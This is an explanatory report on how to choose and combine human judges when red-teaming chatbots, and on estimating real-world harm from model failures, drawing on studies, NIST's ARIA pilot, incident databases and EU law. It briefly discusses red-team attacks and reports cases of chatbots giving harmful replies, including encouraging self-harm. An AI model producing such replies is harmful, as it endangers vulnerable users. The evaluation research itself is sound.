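Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of four sets of conversations: their own, those from Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study at Anthropic, those from a public contest at DEF CON in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each set, used software to sort them all into 20 clusters by meaning, and named the clusters by hand. The table combines some of these clusters.

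| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and hate | 51% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Crime and malicious requests | 4% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| Passwords and personal data | under 1% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

STAR's instructions steered people towards the intended subjects. The other two exercises gave people more freedom, but they also clustered around certain subjects, though different ones. More than two fifths of the users' complaints concerned advice, software or images, which the red teamers hardly covered.

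However, complaints are a poor guide to how serious a harm is. A customer who receives a joke about Mexican gardeners may enjoy it, and the people it demeans may never see it. Someone who gets worse help because of their English can't see what other customers received. The complaints do show that all three exercises missed much of what annoyed users in 2023, partly because STAR's testers could not upload files.

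### What later studies add

The later experiment by Feffer and colleagues, described above, supports the idea that instructions affect results, although its testers were AI models. Gaikwad cites STAR in support of the coverage-gap argument but doesn't test it.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people can speak for others. Participants estimated what share of men or women would find an online comment toxic, and their estimates were compared with what men and women had said for themselves. People were less accurate about the other gender than about their own, especially when women estimated men's views. This supports matching judges to the group whose views are being assessed, since outsiders may not be able to correct for their own perspective even when they try.

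Some group differences are small, though. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) analysed 12,489 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Black raters averaged 0.052 above the overall mean, while the averages for men and women were both within 0.006 of it. This suggests that matching is most useful when the content is about the group, but the comments were general, so the result doesn't show that men and women would agree about sexist ones.

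### When disagreement is error and when it is information

Even with matching, the judges in STAR often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of this disagreement came from unclear rules. Under the rules, the model must not "promote" hatred, and judges disagreed about whether a story that depicts racism promotes it. They also disagreed about whether to blame the model when a user had tricked it. Adding more judges would not solve this, because judges who interpret a rule differently are answering different questions. The team has to decide what the rule means and then ask the judges again.

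Other disagreements come from mistakes. A tired judge may overlook the one offensive sentence in a long conversation, and will usually change the rating when someone points it out.

A disagreement is informative when careful people understand the rule the same way and still differ. Suppose a customer who uses a wheelchair asks the shop's chatbot which raised bed is the right height. The chatbot recommends a suitable one, then says how inspiring it is that the customer still gardens and suggests that a carer do the planting. Five people, two of whom use wheelchairs, judge whether the reply is demeaning. The two wheelchair users say it is, while the other three find it friendly and say it isn't. The reply passes by a majority vote of three to two, and the final record omits the objection.

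Most panels would include fewer wheelchair users than this one. If a group makes up 10% of the judges, it will hold a majority on fewer than 1% of randomly chosen panels of five. If every member of the group objected to a reply and nobody else did, the reply would still pass a majority vote more than 99% of the time.

A team can often tell these cases apart by asking judges for their reasons, as STAR did, and having the same people judge again after it clarifies the rule. If the disagreement disappears, the rule was probably unclear. If judges still differ by group, a vote would hide a difference that the team needs to know about.

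### Majority vote, full distributions or arbitration

Majority voting works well for questions with a correct answer, such as whether the chatbot misstated the returns policy, but it is a bad way to decide whether something demeans a minority. It is inexpensive, and when there is a correct answer, independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

A team can instead keep the full distribution of ratings for each group. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example in which four men and four women rated the same comment on a five-point scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive). Two men chose 0.25 and two chose 0.5. Two women chose 0, one chose 0.5 and one chose 1. Both groups average 0.375, so reporting only the average would hide that one woman found the comment very offensive.

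Four people are far too few to establish how women in general would react, so a reliable distribution of reactions takes many judges. Even then, the team would have to decide whether to change the chatbot. If it treated any objection from a group member as a failure, large panels would fail almost everything. With ten judges who each had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless reply, at least one would object 65% of the time.

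Arbitration produces a decision without a large panel, and the arbitrator has to consider the reasons on both sides. In STAR, arbitrators usually agreed partly with each judge and explained how they had weighed the arguments. But the evidence for arbitration comes from reading these explanations. Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether arbitrated verdicts were more consistent than a third independent opinion, and another arbitrator might have decided differently.

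The two-step threshold also misses some important disagreements. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart, so STAR did not send these cases to an arbitrator even though the judges had reached opposite conclusions. A team that needs a yes-or-no verdict should arbitrate these cases too. Arbitration can't help when both judges miss the same problem, which is another reason to choose the first two judges carefully.

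In the wheelchair example, it would be best to keep every rating with its reason, have another wheelchair user arbitrate, and report the judges' original split alongside the arbitrator's verdict. A manager who overrules the arbitrator would then have to do so openly.

### Objections to demographic matching

The most basic objection is that no group has a single view. One wheelchair user may find the chatbot's praise insulting while another likes it. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes age, gender and education as coarse proxies for perspective, and warns against inferring how a particular older person thinks from an average difference between age groups.

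This is a good reason not to treat one member of a group as its spokesperson, but it doesn't justify leaving members out. Matching is meant to give some of the people affected a say. Several judges from each group, with their differences reported, would do that better than one or two.

STAR had 313 participants, including about 23 Asian and six non-binary people, and the researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they had planned. Six people can point out a problem but are too few to show how common a view is. Amin and colleagues measured a group's opinion of each comment using ratings from at least 50 of its members. A team with fewer judges from a group should present their objections as findings to investigate and avoid quoting percentages for the group.

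Matching also places a burden on the people it is meant to help. The smaller the group, the more abuse about themselves each member has to read. Members also have to disclose personal details, which could identify them in a small panel. STAR paid participants for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no incentive to rush. It also gave them breaks and ways to opt out.

Its results suggest another way to reduce the burden. Members of a group were no better than outsiders at getting the model to break the assigned rule, so a team can ask outsiders to write most of the attacks and reserve members' time for judging. However, members may write more realistic attacks, and a success rate would not measure realism.

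### Who judges in practice

Few researchers choose their judges this carefully. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets. All had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Several had worked with specialists in other fields, but none had done so for red teaming.

Eight interviewees used some form of human evaluation. They recruited judges from an online crowdwork site or asked students and colleagues, and most had no particular criteria for choosing them. One said his judges had graduate degrees and a good understanding of English. The interviewers found that people often didn't specify who was at risk and assessed harm to a generic user.

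Some interviewees had noticed the limits of their own judgement. One struggled to decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his own country and the one he was working in. Another was building a dataset about stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. This may have been sensible for a US product, but it would remove the stigmas that a US team doesn't know about.

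Only three of the 22 interviewees worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how large companies choose judges. The study still matters because other teams reuse these datasets. Ten interviewees had built on existing datasets, usually accepting the definitions of harm that came with them.

Bringing in outsiders at the end may not be enough. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members who take part in evaluations rarely have real influence over what is measured. In the wheelchair example, wheelchair users would be applying a definition of "demeaning" that they had no part in writing.

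### What local experts add

A project in sub-Saharan Africa involved experts earlier. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google and Makerere University in Uganda worked with local researchers to choose sensitive subjects, then recruited experts in them, including doctors, teachers, religious leaders and bankers. After training, 155 experts wrote 8,091 questions likely to draw harmful answers, working in seven languages. The project credited them as authors of the data.

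*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) turned some of the English questions into a test for automated judges. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. A tester elsewhere might well think of misinformation about smoking, but probably not of this belief.

The experts worked only on the questions. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond to each question. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages. Four native speakers checked 20 items each, in four of the ten languages in the final test. The "correct" verdicts therefore come from models, and the experts did not confirm that the rules reflected local norms.

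The researchers then asked 15 models to identify the conversations that broke the rules. The table shows four of the models. The F1 score combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of violations caught, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversations | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
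| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Most of the models did worse outside English, so a judge that is accurate in English may not be accurate in Yoruba or Ewe. Translation errors may explain part of the drop. Translating the rules as well as the conversations lowered the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score by almost 30 points, so a team using it would do better to leave the rules in English.

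Even in English, error rates were higher for politics (6.5%) and for culture and religion (6.3%) than for education (5.3%). Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this to the need for local knowledge, which is plausible, but the differences are small.

The study doesn't measure how much the experts contributed, because it has no comparison set written without them. The example about smokers suggests that the experts added situations more than new types of harm, since the project team had already chosen broad themes such as misinformation and hate speech. Researchers could learn more by having the same experts review the rules and verdicts as well as write the questions.

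### Can models stand in for the people affected?

Recruiting is slow and expensive, so some teams ask a model to judge as a member of a group would. The strongest evidence in favour comes from Amin and colleagues, who asked models what percentage of a group would find each of 120 comments toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

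That is a real saving, but the standard is low. A single yes-or-no answer is a very noisy measure of what a group thinks. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the share in a random sample of three to five women will typically be off by 22 to 28 percentage points. The model does well because it gives nearly the same estimate each time, whereas answers vary from person to person.

The advantage also shrinks where it would be most useful. In a second dataset, one model's errors grew as the groups became more specific, and were generally larger for less common groups. People were significantly better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues add that people should take part in some decisions because those decisions affect them, however accurate an estimate is.

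Occhipinti and colleagues tested a more common approach, in which the model receives a demographic profile and answers as that person. They compared how 23 open-weight models and 971 people rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Without a profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people, so leaving out the profile does not make a model a neutral judge.

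Adding a profile often made this worse. Telling instruction-trained models (the kind people normally use) to answer as a Black person moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters. The profile raised the ratings by 0.080 on average, although the real difference was only 0.052. A female profile raised them by 0.039, although women hardly differed from the average. The models' ratings seem to reflect an assumption that these groups take offence easily. Profiles did not work any better with larger models, but the largest had 70 billion parameters, so this result may not apply to the best current models.

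Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found a similar problem when models described themselves in character. The models used less varied language for Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters than for other groups, and more words that marked those characters as different.

The two 2026 studies conflict less than they appear to. Estimating a group's average opinion is easier than reproducing the range of views within it, and asking "what share of women would object?" leads to less role play than "answer as a woman". Both studies also found models less reliable for minorities, whom matching is mainly meant to include.

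Simulated raters are therefore more useful for choosing which replies people should read than for replacing those people. The shop could have a model estimate how different groups of customers would react to 1,000 replies, then send the 50 with the largest predicted differences to members of those groups. It should add 50 chosen at random from the rest, because the model may have predicted no objection to the reply about the carer.

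## How can testers tell whether a failure would harm people in real use?

Judges may agree that an answer is wrong or demeaning without knowing whether it will hurt anyone. To find out, testers have to estimate how often the answer would occur in ordinary use and what people would do after reading it. Testing the model alone is a poor way to predict what people would do. In a randomised study of medical advice, three chatbots did far better on their own than people did when using them.

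### From a bad answer to a harm

Suppose the garden shop's chatbot sometimes tells customers that a faulty kettle cannot go back. A tester can trace the path from that answer to a harm with five questions:

1. How often does the answer occur in ordinary use?
2. Who sees it? A customer may believe it, while a member of staff would correct it.
3. Do they act on it, for instance by throwing the kettle away?
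4. What follows? Here the customer loses the price of a kettle.
5. Can anyone undo it? The shop can still pay the refund, if it learns who is owed one.

If the chatbot has a million conversations a year and makes this mistake in 0.1% of them, it gives 1,000 wrong answers. If 5% of the customers who receive one act on it, 50 people are affected, assuming each has only one such conversation. But if the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3%, and the share who act from 2% to 12%, the number of people affected could be anywhere from 6 to 360.

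The severity of the harm matters as well as the number of people affected. In the earlier greenhouse example, the chatbot recommended fuel-burning products for enclosed spaces without a warning in 17% of the test conversations. If 200 of the million real conversations concern such a purchase and the chatbot fails at the same rate, it would give 34 dangerous answers. People who ask this question usually plan to use the heater, so perhaps half would follow the advice. That puts 17 people at risk, about a third as many as the kettle mistake affects, but they could die of carbon monoxide poisoning.

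### Harms that take another route

These five questions suit a single bad answer to a single user. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, some of which don't fit this pattern. Students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, who had never used the app. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that in a case like this no single message has to break a safety rule, so a judge who reads one answer at a time could pass them all.

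In a third case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues consider the model's error ordinary. It became serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 of the incidents mainly to the way people and organisations deployed or governed the system, 297 to misuse and 196 to the model's own behaviour. The coders agreed only moderately on these causes, and the boundaries are debatable. For example, Jiao and colleagues classed the Snapchat chatbot's discussion of unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds as a deployment failure, but a red teamer posing as a 13-year-old could have found it. So the counts don't show that red teaming would have missed most of these harms, but they do suggest that testers should examine the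 whole product and the procedures around it.

### Why an attack success rate cannot supply the first number

Testers choose messages that are likely to cause failures, and customers don't. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on how common each kind of message is:

rate in use = sum of (share of conversations of each kind × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a role-play attack occurs in only ten of a million conversations and works 40% of the time, causing four failures. A plain question about returns occurs in 100,000 of those conversations and leads to a failure 0.5% of the time, causing 500. A red-team report that ranked the two by attack success rate would wrongly put the role-play attack first.

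With a determined attacker, the success rate matters more, because one success may be enough to steal many customers' data. But the shop would still need to know how many people are attacking it, which is hard to find out. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that attackers don't announce themselves and that failed attacks go unreported. They could not establish a trend for either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

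Mengesha and colleagues' main example shows how easily people can use a test result as a rate of failure in ordinary use. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that figure to all the main chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose, while their share of the conversations fell from about 60% to about a third.

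However, the shares of bad responses came from OpenAI's tests on conversations it called "challenging". If ordinary conversations are easier for the model, both totals are too high. The downward trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they found only a 59% chance that use had risen while bad responses per conversation had fallen. Even correct totals would not show how many people the bad responses harmed.

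### Where better evidence comes from

No single source answers all five questions, so a team usually has to combine several.

| Source | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Whether an answer is wrong and how bad the result could be | What people would do with the answer |
| Study with users | Whether people understand an answer and act on it | Rare failures, and behaviour when the stakes are real |
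| Field test | What people ask and receive in everyday use | Rare failures and later consequences |
| Monitoring after release | How often a failure occurs | What happens after the conversation ends |
| Incident reports | That a harm can happen, and how | How common it is, and harms nobody reports |

Testers can study how users would respond to a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. The shop could show 400 volunteers the wrong answer about kettles, ask what they would do next, and then correct the answer. If 20 said they would throw the kettle away, the share of users who act on the answer would be between about 3% and 8%, although people don't always do what they say they will.

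### Medical chatbots with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, for conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right next step for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

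The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

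They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Separately, they had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each model, a common way to test chatbots without recruiting people.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right next step about as often as the people with chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

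The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% of cases when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' advice was also sometimes inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

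People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and about a third were correct. The conditions people finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 39%.

The gap for naming conditions may look larger than it is. One correct condition was enough to score, so a model that listed several had more chances than a person, who listed 1.3 on average. Choosing the next step doesn't have this problem, and the gap for that was at least about 12 points. The study also used written scenarios, so nobody was ill, frightened or in pain.

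Simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated patients chose the right step 10 points more often, people did so only 2 to 3 points more often, and for naming conditions there was no visible relationship. These estimates are rough because each comes from ten scenarios, but they are a reason for caution in automated red teaming, where a model often plays the user.

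Exam questions were no better as a guide to how people would do with the models' help. The models usually passed medical licensing questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. More medical knowledge would not by itself fix the problem, since the models could already give most of the answers. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation might help more, but only a new study with people could confirm this.

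The control group also matters for judging harm, because a person who makes a wrong decision with a chatbot might have made the same one after searching the web. In this study, the chatbots did not measurably improve or worsen people's choice of what to do.

### Field tests and NIST's pilot

A field test lets people use a system for ordinary purposes and records what happens. NIST combined a field test with other tests in a pilot of its ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

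NIST tested AI applications, including meal and trip planners, at three levels. Model testing used a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by suggesting a recipe with an ingredient the user couldn't eat. In field testing, people planned their own meals or trips, then rated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. These ratings give some evidence of whether people act on an answer. NIST wants field testing to show whether, how often and for whom a system has good or bad effects.

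NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The scores come from trained annotators and, for the tests with people, also from the testers' questionnaires.

| Level of testing | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

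NIST warns against comparing the columns, because the applications and tasks differ. The level of testing that produced the worst score was different in each column. A team that ran only the fixed prompts would have thought the trip planner almost free of risk, and a team that ran only a field test would have missed most of the meal planner's problems. But model testing used three to eight prompts per task, so its scores could easily change with a different set of prompts.

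The pilot tested a method more than it measured harm. NIST used television spoilers, which are harmless, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. The questionnaires also recorded what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do. Someone who plans to cook a recipe may notice that it contains nuts before eating the meal.

### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can sample real conversations and measure the failure rate directly. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of conversations, people would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find ten examples. An automated judge can reduce how much they have to read, as long as they also check a sample of the conversations it marks as acceptable.

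The shop can sometimes find out what customers did after the chatbot answered them. Its sales records would show how many customers bought a gas heater after the chatbot recommended one for a greenhouse, and the shop could then warn them. It would not learn that a customer had thrown a kettle away unless it asked. Monitoring also starts only after people have encountered the failure, so it is a poor way to discover that an answer could kill someone.

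### Incident reports and their skew

Incident databases collect reported cases of harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds them automatically in a service covering over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them.

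Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass to appear in either database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up and judged relevant. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

Some harms are more likely than others to get through the filters. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may be in the news within a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, a harm that may never make the news. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. An absence of reports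 from Yoruba speakers is therefore very weak evidence that a product is safe for them.

Counting entries is unreliable as a way to measure how often harm occurs, even for well-covered harms. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD monitor when they searched for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, mostly because two of them described a widespread problem instead of a single event.

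Incident reports are more useful for showing what can go wrong. A red team could turn the Baltimore case into a test of what staff do when the detector raises a false alarm.

### Putting findings into an impact assessment

An impact assessment documents whom a system may affect, how, and what its operator will do about it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, what to record and how to connect the assessment to an organisation's risk management. Following the standard is voluntary unless another rule or a contract requires it.

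A red-team finding needs more than a success rate to be useful in such a document. The entry for the heater might look like this:

| Question | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be hurt? | Customers, and anyone in the same enclosed space | Expert review |
| How often would it happen? | 34 dangerous answers a year | 17% from tests; 200 conversations from a sample of chat logs |
| Would people act on it? | About half | Assumption, to check against sales |
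| How bad could it be? | Death, which nobody can undo | Expert review |
| What else protects people? | A warning on the heater's box | Not known how many customers read it |
| What will the shop do? | Block these recommendations until a fix passes the regression test | Decision by a named manager |

The assumption about how many people act affects the result as much as the measured failure rate does. Without the last column, a reader would probably trust both equally.

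### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain other systems, such as those for credit scoring. They will have to send the results to the authority that supervises the market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page. The garden shop would be exempt even for its hiring software, because it is a private business that provides no public service.

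Nobody has to carry out this assessment yet. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. The same law simplified the assessment by letting organisations reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment they already have to make, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. This saves work, but an assessment written about personal data may contain little about dangerous answers.

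The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. These duties probably have little effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, under the amended timetable in *Article 113*. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, though Mengesha and colleagues note that nothing obliges the office to publish the reports. California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and extreme events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. None of these laws would bring the heater advice to public attention.

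A ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose, like the app in the Spanish case, and systems without reasonable safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A red-team report that shows how to reproduce them could therefore become evidence that the company should have foreseen the problem.

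### Decisions that need an accountable person

Testers and software can estimate most of the numbers in an assessment, but a person has to decide what to do about them and take responsibility for the result. The first decision is how severe each harm is. An expert can describe what carbon monoxide does to the body, but deciding whether 17 people in danger matter more than 50 people without a refund is a moral judgement, even if an easy one.

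Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. If 1% of those 17 people died, the chatbot would cause about one death every six years. The shop could prevent these deaths at almost no cost by stopping the chatbot from recommending heaters, so the risk is hard to defend. A hospital might reasonably accept a higher risk from a system that also saves lives, if it had evidence that patients would do worse without the system.

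Someone also has to decide whose concerns come first. Suppose 3,000 customers complain that the chatbot is slow, while 40 wheelchair users receive the patronising reply about gardening and only two complain. A team that ranks problems by complaints will fix the speed first. The manager may choose to fix the reply first, but should have to explain that choice to both groups.

The release decision takes these into account, and it is rarely a simple yes or no. The shop could delay the launch, remove the heater advice, or start with 5% of customers and stop if a specified problem appears. It could also release the chatbot without fixing the kettle fault if every answer about returns linked to the correct policy and the shop promised to pay any refunds the chatbot wrongly refused.

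### When human review is a formality

Critics object that human sign-off often does nothing except give people someone to blame. By the time the reviewer sees the findings, the company may have announced a launch date, and the team that wants to launch may have written the summary. A reviewer with 300 findings and a two-hour meeting has only 24 seconds for each. If a model has already marked each finding as minor, automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to agree.

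The objection is a good one, but it applies to reviews that lack certain conditions, such as a reviewer who can stop the release without asking the person whose bonus depends on it. In the Baltimore case, a staff member who checked the alert could have protected the student only if they had been able to call off the police.

The launch schedule has to include time for the review, since teams will shorten a review that can't delay the launch. It helps to send the reviewer fewer findings, grouped by cause, along with a random sample of those the team considers minor. A reviewer with twenty findings and two hours would have only six minutes for each.

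The reviewer also needs relevant knowledge, or access to people who have it. A software manager may not know that a greenhouse traps carbon monoxide, and a doctor may not know how patients phrase their symptoms to a chatbot. Reviewers also have reason to be cautious because Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to pick out the right answer even when a model had given it to them.

Finally, the reviewer should write down the reasons for the decision, including any objections they overruled and what they expect to happen. A company can use these records to check whether reviews affect releases. If none of the last 50 reviews delayed or altered a release, the products may have been unusually good or the reviews may have been a formality, and reading a few of the written reasons would usually be enough to tell which. For the heater, the manager might write that they expect no more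 than one dangerous answer a month after the fix. If they find five in the first month's chat logs, they have to reopen the decision.
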